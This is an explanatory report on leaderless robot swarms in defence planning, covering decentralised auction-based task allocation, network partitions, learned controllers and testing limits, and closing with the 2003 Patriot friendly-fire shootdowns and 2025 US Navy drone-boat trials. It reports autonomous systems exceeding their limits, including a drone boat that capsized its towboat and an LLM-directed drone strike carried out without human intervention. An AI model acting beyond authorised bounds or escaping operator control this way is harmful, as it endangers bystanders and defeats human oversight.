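# Groups of autonomous robots without a central controller, and why defence planners struggle to coordinate them

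## What these systems are and what defence planners have to coordinate

A multicomponent robotic system is a group of robots, such as drones, boats or ground vehicles, that work as one system. In many newer designs, the robots divide a job among themselves by radio, with no central computer or human telling each machine what to do. Armies, police forces, delivery companies and rescue services have uses for such groups. These organisations share airspace, waterways and radio frequencies, but no single chain of command covers them all.

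In a hypothetical exercise, an army unit uses twenty small drones to search for a vehicle on a range beside a town. Each drone chooses its own patch of ground based on messages from its neighbours. When one drone fails and falls, the others spread out to fill the gap, and the edge of the group moves 200 metres west, over a public road. A police officer is flying a drone along that road to look for a missing walker, and a delivery company's drones cross it every few minutes at about the same height. The army drones have done what their designers intended, but the map that the planning officer drew that morning no longer shows the area they are flying in.

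That officer is a defence planner, someone who decides which forces operate where and when, under whose authority and with what equipment. Much of the job is deconfliction, which means keeping separate users of the same space, time or radio frequency from interfering with each other.

### Separate, linked and modular robots

The term "multicomponent robotic system" comes from academic robotics. In *On the potential contributions of hybrid intelligent approaches to Multicomponent Robotic System development*, Duro, Graña and de Lope (2010) described a field moving from controlling one robot to controlling many robots, or robots with many parts. They saw its central problem as "how to coordinate multiple robotic elements in order to perform useful tasks". Research on that problem deals with three kinds of system.

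The army drones in the example are separate machines connected only by radio. In a linked system, the robots are physically connected. *Linked multi-component mobile robots*, by Echegoyen, Villaverde and colleagues, defines such a system as a group of mobile robots carrying a passive object such as a hose or a wire. A modular system consists of units that can join into a larger robot and separate again. *Distributed Multi Robot Lunar Cargo Transportation via Phase Decomposed Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one with a two-wheeled base and a seven-jointed arm, which operators can use separately or bolt together. Sometimes the units join up by themselves. Mondada and Dorigo reported trials in which up to six randomly scattered robots assembled into one machine and hauled a heavy object towards a light.

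The distinction matters because control software that works for one kind can fail on another. A doctoral thesis from the University of the Basque Country, *Reinforcement learning for linked multicomponent robotic systems* (2012), showed this in simulation. Several robots had to follow a path in formation. Each ran its own controller, and the robots exchanged messages until they agreed on an estimate of where the rearmost one was. They completed the path. The experiment then added a spring between neighbours, which pulled only when the gap between them exceeded a set length, and changed nothing else. The same controllers could no longer do the task. Planners seeking assurance, the testing and evidence that justify trust in a system, can therefore learn little about robots that tug on one another from tests of robots that move freely.

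Most of the trouble over shared airspace concerns separate machines, especially swarms. A swarm here means many separate robots under decentralised control, where each robot decides what to do based on its own sensors and messages from nearby robots. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, defines swarms in nearly the same way. He excludes formations in which a human pilots each machine, as well as groups that follow stored programs with no network between them, since those groups cannot react to events collectively.

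### Three meanings of "without central control"

"Without a central controller" can mean that no central computer runs the group, that no human directs each machine, or that no outside authority can see or stop the group. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

People can still closely steer robots that run decentralised software. *Designing for Distributed Heterogeneous Modularity* (2025) describes MoonBots, modular robots whose software runs as many independent components on different computers. In one trial, two people drove a single assembled robot, one steering the front half and the other the rear. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a control mode in which a person flies one simulated drone and the others follow by their own rules, which keep the group within contact. In this mode, the 20 participants in his study finished their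 task faster when the hand controller pushed back to signal strain in the formation.

Conversely, a team of robots can have a central computer but very little human direction. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations*, imagine a squad of robots left to guard a building that an infantry platoon has cleared. One option they discuss is a chief robot that takes the mission from a soldier, assigns jobs such as patrolling the second floor, collects reports and revises the plan.

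The claim about outside authority matters most to everybody else in the air, and it can be true for some people and false for others. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human "in the loop" makes the tactical decisions. A human "on the loop" sets the mission and can abort it at any moment. A human "out of the loop" has only defined in advance what the machines may attack. All three terms describe the group's own operator. The army unit in the example may be able to recall its drones within seconds, but the police officer on the road still has no way to stop them and perhaps no way to know that they are coming.

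| | Central computer | Human directing each machine | Someone outside the group who can see or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone light show | Yes: a computer works out every path before take-off | No | Usually: the operator can land the fleet, and the show stays at one announced site |
| Remotely piloted drone | None needed for a single machine | Yes | The pilot can while the radio link holds; other people need their own means of detection |
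| Swarm | No | No | Depends on the design, the radio link and who is asking |

A drone light show looks much like a swarm to a spectator, but it is easier for a planner because its organiser can hand over every flight path the day before. That would have been impossible for Perdix, a group of 103 small drones that the US Department of Defense released in a 2016 test. Hälterlein reports that, according to the department, the drones decided collectively when they had finished a task and then flew on to the next one, rather than following a synchronised program.

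### Why armies want it, and why civilian users do too

One military reason to avoid central control is that an enemy can jam radio signals. A drone that waits for orders is useless once its radio is jammed, whereas a swarm can operate with little communication. The German manufacturer Helsing says that its HX-2 attack drone can find and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection, but Hälterlein, who quotes the company, warns against taking such claims at face value. Communication can also fail without enemy action. Young and Kott point out that robots patrolling different floors of a building may be unable to keep up frequent, reliable radio contact.

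Armies also expect to lose machines, and a well-designed swarm can do without any one of its members, whereas a central controller is a single point of failure. A few of the Perdix drones appeared to crash during the test, and the Pentagon office in charge presented this as a strength because the group could rearrange itself to keep its coverage. The same behaviour pushed the invented army drones over the road.

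Operators are also in short supply. In the guarded-building mission, the soldier in charge of the robots has moved on with the platoon and is probably still fighting, so he can give them only a little attention. The US research agency DARPA also sought to reduce the need for drone operators through a programme called CODE, in which a group of drones would propose joint actions and one supervisor would approve or reject them. By 2021, at least eleven states had announced military swarm research.

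Much of the military reasoning also applies to civilian robots, although their users have no enemy to jam them. Bernard lists search and rescue, environmental monitoring, infrastructure inspection and warehouse work among the uses of multi-robot systems. Several simple robots can replace one complicated machine, the group keeps working if one fails, and an operator can add more robots as the job grows. Civilian robots also have short radio range, limited bandwidth and small batteries. In either setting, one person managing many robots soon has more to attend to than they can handle.

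Letting each robot choose its own actions also reduces computation. If each robot has five possible actions at every step, a controller choosing for ten robots at once has to compare 5¹⁰ combinations, close to ten million, while ten robots choosing separately compare only 50 options between them. *Learning Multirobot Hose Transportation and Deployment by Distributed Round-Robin Q-Learning* (Fernandez-Gauna, Etxeberria-Agiriano and Graña, 2015) describes a method built around this saving for robots moving a hose. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of robots, while that of a single learner grows exponentially.

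Because civilians and soldiers want these robots for overlapping reasons, much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that both can use it. Some of the software is free for anyone to download. A planner therefore cannot assume that the army's group of robots will be the only one in the area.

### Four questions for a planner

The coordination problem comes down to four questions.

1. Who knows where the machines are? Young and Kott want robots to join the tracking systems that already show soldiers the positions of their own side, because a squad that cannot recognise friends risks friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. Such a system gives its members a shared picture, a common record of who is where and doing what. A police drone outside the system does not appear in it.

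2. Who may assign them space and frequencies? An army may control the air over its own range. Over the road next to it a civil aviation authority usually decides, and a different body again may license the radio channels. When the group drifts 200 metres it can pass from one authority to another without anyone having made a decision.

3. Who can stop them? The operator can, as long as the order gets through. Anyone else has to call the operator or use a counter-drone system, equipment that detects, jams, captures or shoots down drones. Here the military reasons for decentralisation work against the planner. A drone that carries on when an enemy jams its radio may also carry on when the police do.

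4. Who answers for harm? If an army drone hits the delivery drone and the wreckage injures a driver, the commander who set the task never chose that flight path. The programmer wrote rules for how neighbours should space themselves and knew nothing of the road. Each of them can point to the other with some justice.

### Planning ahead for a group that adapts

Military planners ordinarily settle most of these questions before anything moves. They give each unit an area, a time window and a set of frequencies, and check that no two allocations overlap, so the units hardly need to talk to one another afterwards. Planners assume, usually without having to say so, that a unit will do roughly what the plan says and will report when it cannot. This is mostly safe with an infantry company or a piloted aircraft, because a person in the unit knows where the boundary runs and why it is there.

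Prediction gets harder when several machines adapt at once, even inside one team. Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues explain that when robots learn side by side, each one's surroundings keep changing because its teammates are changing too. They made the robots act one at a time in a fixed order, so that each could see the effect of its own move. In their simulations, the robots learned to deliver a hose this way, while three rival methods never reached the goal. The fixed order resembles a planner's timetable, but it worked because one design team could impose it on every robot. Defence planners have no one who can impose a timetable on an army, a police force and a delivery company together.

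Hälterlein argues that the difficulty does not come only from immature engineering. Designers of swarms borrowed from complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts affect one another, so that small causes can have large effects. Ants, for example, find a short route to food although no ant knows the layout of the area. Behaviour that arises from such interactions, and is not in any single member's rules, is called emergent, and armies hope to buy swarms that show it. But the same interactions can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. It may start among the robots, in an operator's well-meant command, or in surroundings that the designers did not foresee. An advisory board to the US Department of Defense wrote in 2016 that it would be hard to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

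So on his account, a swarm under too little control may work against its mission and, in the worst case, kill civilians or friendly troops. Too much control removes the adaptability that justified using a swarm, and may itself set off the unwanted behaviour. Military writers have responded by proposing looser command, in which the human states an intent and the swarm works out the details. OFFSET, another DARPA programme, gave commanders of up to 250 robots a playbook of group tactics for this purpose. Hälterlein calls the result governing at the "edge of chaos", a phrase from complexity science for the zone where a system keeps its structure and can still change.

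His evidence is a close reading of public documents, mostly American, which shows how military thinkers understand swarms but not how often real ones misbehave. He also cites a warning about a war machine with "no outside from which to exert control over it". This is best read as an extreme case, because CODE and OFFSET, two of the programmes he describes, both kept a human who could redirect the group. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower claim that a supervisor with an abort button does not remove the risk, because nobody can be certain how even a small change will affect the whole swarm's behaviour.

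Planners can partly solve this problem by restricting where drones can go. They then need to know only that no drone will be over the road at ten past six, not where each one will be. The hose robots have a similar safeguard, which vetoes moves that lead to a failure such as an overstretched hose and lets them choose freely among the rest. A hard boundary in the software might have kept the army drones on their range. But a drone can stay within a boundary only while it can determine its position, and somebody must be able to send it a new boundary when circumstances change. A tight boundary also reduces coverage when a drone falls.

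Deciding how tight to make the boundary means choosing between the two errors Hälterlein describes. He considers this choice mainly from the side of the force that owns the swarm, but other people on the road beside the range also have a stake in it. If the army commander loosens the boundary so that the drones search better, the army benefits, but the police officer and the delivery company bear part of the risk without being consulted.

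## How a leaderless group shares out work, and what happens when its network splits

The hose robots in the simulations by Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues kept out of each other's way by moving in an order that their designers had fixed. Search drones usually have no such order and must settle among themselves who searches what, then settle it again whenever one drops out. A common method is an auction that the drones run without a central auctioneer. Much later work builds on the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a version of this method that Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still treats it as a cornerstone of the field.

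### An auction without an auctioneer

Each drone keeps two lists of the tasks it has claimed. The bundle lists them in the order the drone claimed them, and the path lists them in the order it will carry them out. The drone also records the highest bid it has made or received for every task, which drone made that bid, and the time of its latest information from each of the other drones.

The drone first works alone. For each task it does not hold, it calculates how much its total score would rise if it added the task at the best point in its path, and uses that increase as its bid. It ignores any task for which its record already shows a higher bid, claims the remaining task with its own highest bid, and repeats the calculation until its bundle is full or it can win no more tasks.

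Then the drones send their records to their neighbours, the drones within radio range. Where a neighbour's record shows a higher bid, the drone copies it. Where two records disagree about what a third drone has claimed, the drone generally uses the more recent information. If another drone has outbid it, it gives up that task and every task it claimed afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the earlier task. For example, a drone that planned to search sector 1 first would have reached sector 4 late and bid low for it. Without sector 1 it could get there sooner, so its old bid is too low. The drone then bids again, and the cycle continues until further messages change nothing.

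Suppose three drones are searching three sectors for a missing walker, and each has enough battery for one sector. Each drone bids for sectors based on how close it is to them and how well its camera suits the ground.

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Drone B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone C | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A and B both start by claiming sector 1, where each has its highest bid, and C claims sector 3. When they exchange records, B sees that A's bid of 9 beats its own 8, so it gives up sector 1. It then bids 7 for sector 2, which no other drone claims. The drones have settled on A1, B2 and C3, worth 9 + 7 + 6 = 22. This is the best of the six ways to give each drone one sector. The next best, with A and B swapped, is worth 20.

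### What the proof covers

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones always reach an assignment in which no two hold the same task, if the scoring and the network meet certain conditions.

The scoring condition is that taking on other tasks must never make a task more valuable to a drone. A score that falls with every minute of delay meets this condition, since extra tasks can only make a drone later. A score that subtracts fuel use may break it. If two neighbouring sectors lie far from base, a drone that has won one can search the other for very little extra fuel, so it raises its bid for the second. The proof does not cover that case, and the drones can repeat the same cycle of bids without settling who does what.

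The drones can agree only if messages get through. On a fixed network where all the drones exchange records in step, the maximum number of rounds needed for agreement is the number of tasks assigned multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two drones furthest apart. In the example, that is three rounds if every drone can hear every other, and six if A can reach C only through B. Links may come and go, as long as news can still travel from every drone to every other within some limited time. Real radios do not exchange messages in neat rounds, and *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) presents a later version for drones that send and receive at different times.

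The group can agree on a poor allocation. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that the highest bid wins each time, regardless of what the losers will do next. The proof shows only that the total score is at least half of the best possible, and a group can score close to that minimum. Suppose drone A bids 9 for sector 1 and 8 for sector 2, while drone B bids 8 for sector 1 and 0 for sector 2, which it cannot reach. A wins sector 1 and the group scores 9. If A had taken sector 2 and left sector 1 to B, the group would have scored 16.

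The floor also applies to the scores as the drones calculate them. Choi and colleagues showed that the drones still reach a conflict-free assignment when they disagree about the situation, as they usually will. But the drones accept each other's bids without checking them, so one with a faulty position reading can win a sector it is badly placed to search, and every drone will record it as the winner.

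### When one drone cannot hear the others

If a hill blocks communication between A and the other two before the bidding starts, the result is a network partition, in which a group is split into parts that cannot exchange messages. A and B both claim sector 1, because B never receives A's bid of 9, and C claims sector 3.

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's record | A, with 9 | no bid | no bid |
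| B's and C's records | B, with 8 | no bid | C, with 6 |

Two drones search sector 1 and none searches sector 2. The search is now worth 15 instead of 22, counting sector 1 once at A's higher score, and it is worth nothing if the walker is in sector 2. No drone has malfunctioned, and each part of the group has reached a valid agreement among the drones that could communicate with each other. B and C can detect that sector 2 has no bidder, but each already has as much work as it can do, and neither can tell whether A is there.

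If A comes back into range, one exchange of records fixes the error. B receives the 9, gives up sector 1 and claims sector 2, and the total returns to 22. Whether B has time to search sector 2 depends on when contact returns. Suppose each drone can fly for 20 minutes and needs 12 to search a sector, ignoring the time it takes to fly between them. If contact returns after five minutes, B has 15 minutes left and can finish sector 2. After the eighth minute, it can search only part of it. If the break lasts for the whole flight, the mistake is found only after the drones land. The proof guarantees agreement once messages flow again, but it doesn't take battery life into account.

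If the network breaks after the drones have agreed, they cannot tell whether a silent drone has crashed or is only out of range. Suppose A has won sector 1 and then goes silent. If A is behind a hill, B and C should leave the sector alone, but if A has crashed, one of them should take it over. In the basic algorithm, A's bid of 9 stays in their records, and neither of them can beat it. Designers can add a rule that cancels a drone's claims after a period of silence. If that period is too short, drones will duplicate the work of drones that are only out of range, and if it is too long, a crashed drone's sector will stay empty.

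This failure is awkward for a defence planner because all three drones keep working, and a control station in touch with any of them will receive a report that looks normal. A station that can hear only A will learn that A has sector 1, while one that can hear only C will learn that B has it. Nobody outside the group can say which assignment is in force, because each part of the group has its own and doesn't know about the other's.

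Reconnection also creates a hazard. Suppose the search coordinator is in touch with B and C, sees that sector 2 is free and sends a crewed helicopter there at low altitude. A then comes out from behind the hill, and within seconds B turns towards sector 2. The algorithm has worked correctly, but the coordinator's record, which was correct when the helicopter took off, is now out of date even though no person changed the plan.

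A written fallback would prevent this. Each drone carries a card with a sector printed on it, A to 1, B to 2 and C to 3, and goes there if it loses contact with any teammate. In the example, the card preserves the full 22 through the break, and the coordinator knows where the drones will be. But like the old military timetable, the card has to be written beforehand, and it makes no allowance for a drone that has crashed.

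### What lost messages do in simulation

A network more often loses some messages than splits completely, and the drones themselves can cause this. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) points out that when all of a drone's neighbours broadcast at once, they congest the network and messages are lost, so agreement takes longer. A bigger group has more records to exchange over the same channel.

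Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how degraded communication affects six allocation methods, including the asynchronous bundle algorithm. They simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. In one part of the study, the robots tried to agree on a complete plan before moving. Lott and Honary called a plan viable if it included every target exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same through a series of further checks. Each attempt could last up to 500 rounds of messages.

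With perfect links, the bundle algorithm produced a viable plan in all 100 trials and a stable one in 98. When half of the messages were lost at random, those numbers fell to 35 and 9. In most of those 35 trials, then, the robots reached a complete plan but did not keep it. A planner who asked for the assignment while the plan was complete would have received a correct answer that was soon out of date.

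When the robots were moving, they did not wait for a settled plan, and a mission ended only once they had visited every target. Lost messages led to wasted travel instead, because a robot that had not heard about a teammate's visit to a target went there as well. When the aim was to minimise the team's total travel, the worst method averaged 3.4 duplicate visits per mission under degraded communication, and the best averaged 1.2. This supports the more optimistic half of the planner's lesson, that the group keeps working. It is weaker evidence on safety, because the simulation never dropped the warnings that robots send before moving into a square to avoid collisions. A real radio that drops half of its messages would probably lose some of these warnings too.

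Two of the methods, which depend less on negotiation, produced a viable and stable plan in every trial, even when half of the messages were lost. In one, each robot works out the best assignment for the whole team and takes its own part of it. Robots that start with the same facts and apply the same rule get the same answer, and in this test they needed no messages about the assignment. In the other, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and checks the prediction against whatever messages it receives.

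In the search for the walker, B would have done better with this method. Knowing where A was and what A would bid, B would have expected A to take sector 1 and gone to sector 2 itself. The method's weakness is that it relies on the robots sharing the same facts. In the test, every robot knew all the targets and starting positions, and none moved while they planned. If A had crashed on take-off and B had not heard, B would still have left sector 1 to A.

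Another approach is to prevent the network from splitting. Bernard extended a method that summarises the network's connectivity in a single number, λ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue, a standard quantity in matrix algebra, of a table with a row and a column for each robot, each robot's number of links on the diagonal, and −1 wherever two robots are linked. For three drones that can all hear each other, λ₂ is 3. If A can reach C only through B, it is 1, and if A is cut off, it is 0. Each robot estimates λ₂ from local messages and moves to keep it above a minimum. Bernard's full version gives links different strengths, depending on distance and on whether the robots can see each other, and it kept six simulated quadrotors connected as they moved.

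This reduces the area the drones can cover, because drones that must stay in touch cannot spread out as far. It also relies on controlling the robots' positions, which does not help against an enemy who jams the radio at any distance. Bernard left the problem of recovering from a temporary disconnection to future work.

### Two field trials, as their makers report them

In 2026 two sets of companies announced that they had shown groups of real drones carrying on through losses of this kind.

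Tashi Network, which makes coordination software, and the drone manufacturer DroneVerse ran the Indian trial in the Delhi region. They announced it on 23 June in a release that Aviation & Defence Universe published as *Autonomous Edge Native Drone Swarms Unveiled in India* (2026). Over 72 hours, the companies flew drones in 30-minute cycles over 20,000 square metres. In one mission, surveillance drones found a target and requested permission from a person on the ground, after which the drones coordinated with each other to have another aircraft deliver its load. In the other, a simulated search and rescue, the drones divided the ground into equal slices. When one drone returned with a low battery, the rest changed their routes to cover its slice.

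Unlike an auction, this design gives every drone a copy of the whole plan. The drones keep these copies consistent through a shared record in which entries point back to earlier ones. If a drone leaves, the others apply the same rule to the same plan, so they all arrive at the same division of its work. That should suit the case the companies describe, in which one drone leaves and the rest can still communicate. A drone with a low battery also has time to announce that it is leaving.

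A split down the middle would be a much harder test. If each half of the group assumed the other was lost, it would divide the whole search area among its own members. The search would have no gaps, but two sets of drones would fly over the same ground without knowing each other's routes. The release mentions no such test, and it doesn't give the number of drones, the number of missions or how often the reallocation failed. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, carried the same account and quoted only the heads of the two companies, who say they now plan trials with larger formations.

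In the other announcement, on 9 September, Lockheed Martin (2026) described a defensive system called CARI (Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept), which it had taken to a US Army exercise. A radar detects a group of hostile drones, and a truck-mounted launcher releases defending drones that form a three-dimensional wall across the attackers' path. The system recalculates the wall as the attackers move or split up. Lockheed Martin reports that the wall "remained effective after two drones temporarily lost connectivity".

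That result is hard to assess because the company does not give the size of the group, and losing contact with two drones out of six would matter far more than with two out of fifty. It also does not say how long the drones were out of contact or how it judged the wall to be effective. CARI may not be leaderless either, since a command module calculates the formation and assigns tasks to the drones, and a ground station lets one operator manage them all. A drone that loses contact with such a module may hold the last position it received, which would keep the wall intact until the attackers changed direction. The announcement does not cover what would happen if the command module itself failed, which is the problem decentralised control is supposed to solve.

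Both trials make it plausible that a group of real drones can keep working after losing one or two members, though both accounts come from companies with a product to sell. Neither trial tested a network split in which each part keeps making decisions.

### When the drones learn their behaviour

In all of these methods, a person has written the rule that divides the work, but robots can also learn how to divide it. Engineers commonly train them together in a simulator, where a central program tracks every robot's position and action and scores the team's result. Each robot's software adjusts over many thousands of attempts until the team does well. The engineers then remove the central program, and each robot acts on what it can sense and hear for itself. This eases the difficulty that Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues met with robots learning side by side, because during training the central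 program can account for every robot's actions.

The result can be quick and flexible, and may cope with a partition better than an auction does. If the simulator often cut A off from the others, B may have learned to go to sector 2 whenever A is silent. But if the engineers never simulated that kind of break, B's response is unpredictable.

A learned system also gives the planner less to inspect. In the auction, anyone who recovers drone B can read in its record that it held sector 1 with a bid of 8, and see that A's bid never arrived. A learned system may have no such record, only a large set of numbers that turn sensor readings into movements. There is usually no proof, either, that two drones will not choose the same sector. Engineers can penalise collisions and duplicated work during training, which makes both less frequent but does not rule them out.

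General-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots, also let an operator assign a task in ordinary language. TechSpot, a technology news site, described a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) planned the mission. It passed parts of the plan to models about a tenth of its size aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. These smaller models issued their own commands to the machines' steering and flight software. Without human intervention, the vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

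This system has a chain of command, because a single large model made the plan, but each smaller model chose how to carry out its part. If a link breaks, the models on either side have to interpret an old instruction in a new situation, and no formula determines how they will do so. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to use AI in defence to stay competitive. But in TechSpot's account, he also points out that it is hard to verify whether such models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI's founders say they build the software to follow rules of engagement and the laws of war. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

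### Why nobody can test every case

Even Lott and Honary's small simulation has too many possible situations to test them all. Each of the four robots can be on any of 361 squares, which gives 361⁴ combinations, or about 17 billion. Each of the 12 one-way links between robots either works or does not, which multiplies the total by 4,096. Each of the ten targets may or may not have been visited, which multiplies it by another 1,024. The result is about 7 × 10¹⁶ situations, which would take a computer more than two thousand years to check at a million per second.

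That covers a single layout of the targets. There are about eight billion billion ways to place ten targets on the grid, and the main part of the study sampled 500 of them. It took 112,500 simulations, which is a lot for a benchmark but a tiny fraction of the possible cases. For the army unit with twenty drones, the links alone can be on or off in 2³⁸⁰ combinations, a number with 115 digits. Wind, failing sensors and other people's aircraft would add still more cases.

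Testers therefore have to rely on a sample of flights. If a group completes 300 flights without a failure, its operators can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one flight in a hundred. They would need roughly 30,000 flights without a failure to be as confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand. These results hold only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

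Results from small tests can also be misleading about large groups or long task lists. One of Lott and Honary's methods, in which each robot breeds and improves plans for the whole team, was reliable on the smaller problems with a quarter of the messages lost. At the same rate of loss, it produced no viable plans with 25 or 50 targets. They also compared how much computing each method needed when the robots planned while stationary and while moving. With ten targets, the methods ranked in nearly the same order in both cases. With 50 targets, the order was closer to reversed. A buyer who used a small bench test to choose the method that needed the least computing could end up with one of those that needed more in the field.

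A mathematical proof avoids the counting problem because it covers every situation that meets its conditions. This is a strong reason to prefer an auction to a learned system where both would work. Testers then have the more manageable task of estimating how often the real scoring rule and the real radio network will break those conditions. For a group that has to work through jamming, the network may break them most of the time.

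A hard boundary, like the one that might have kept the army drones on their range, is easier to test because engineers can check it on one drone. Whether that drone stays inside the line need not depend on what nineteen others have agreed. That may be enough for the police officer on the road, but the search coordinator also needs to know that some drone is in sector 2, which engineers can't establish by testing a single drone.

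## Two accidents: Patriot missiles in 2003 and US Navy drone boats in 2025

Testing a single machine also reveals little about how it will behave around machines that other people built and command. This gap in testing contributed to the deaths of two British airmen in Kuwait in 2003, and it probably contributed to accidents in US Navy drone-boat trials in 2025. Neither case involved a swarm, because a human crew operates a Patriot battery, and the reports on the boats describe problems with individual craft and the software running them, not with a group dividing up work.

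### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, its batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. Fighting aircraft was not generally part of that job, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried it electronically, received no answer and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and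 killed both men aboard instantly. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

The query was part of a system called identification friend or foe, or IFF, in which equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically replies with the right code. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started and found it working. The navigator checked his switches in flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack and that the missing Mode 1 codes made the attack more likely.

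The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit worked apart from its headquarters. The inquiry thought that with a fuller view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The poor connection may also explain why the codes never arrived.

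The people who wrote the Tornado's return procedure had not accounted for the Patriots' positions or the range of their missiles either. A US-led centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the American Patriots. Liaison staff connected the two headquarters. The Tornado crew flew at the published speeds and heights. They also had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

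The ministry says that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, Hawley (2007) says they had less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry had witness statements, the wreckage and the flight recorder. Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing how fast crews must act against ballistic missiles.

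### What the inquiries blamed

Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, and the inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from all over the world and was so broad that a Tornado descending to land could match it. The inquiry thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

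Ten days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

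A small error rate matters a great deal at that ratio. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, which would be an excellent result in a trial. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The real share was somewhat lower. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired on eleven targets, of which two, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

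The crews were poorly prepared to doubt an alarm. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry found the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

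The Board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were also much weaker than people assumed, and the Board wrote that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". Planners tended to take it for granted that each system received the others' data and could match its own radar tracks with theirs.

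It proposed repairing Mode 4, giving the battery's operators more control, improving their view of the airspace and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry made twelve recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure.

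Progress in the United States was slow. Hawley's team watched a test of new Patriot software in 2006 and found that simulated friendly fire, lost tracks and broken network connections still happened far too often. In September 2016, the Army began operational tests of another upgrade, intended partly to improve identification, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

### The drone-boat trials of 2025

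The boats were part of Replicator, a billion-dollar Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. The Navy bought hulls and software separately, so one company's boat might run another's software.

In May 2025, about thirty drone boats running Lattice, a program from the defence company Anduril, rejected their instructions and sat idle in the water. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post hostile to Anduril. The Navy told the newspaper that it had handled the exercise safely, although four sailors raised serious concerns in a follow-up report. Designers would usually want failing boats to stop, but thirty stopped boats are an obstacle to everyone else on the water.

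The next failure, on 23 June, was more dangerous. Katrina Manson describes it in a passage from her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled...* (2026). Support vessels were towing GARCs, 16-foot drone boats from BlackSea Technologies, out of a Californian harbour with the drones' engines in neutral. One drone, running software from the defence company L3Harris, switched into autonomous mode while still on its tow line. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it. It accelerated, swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned back towards him at speed, and nobody has explained why. Another captain put his own vessel in the way, and a third boat pulled the first captain out without serious injury. The episode lasted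 about three minutes.

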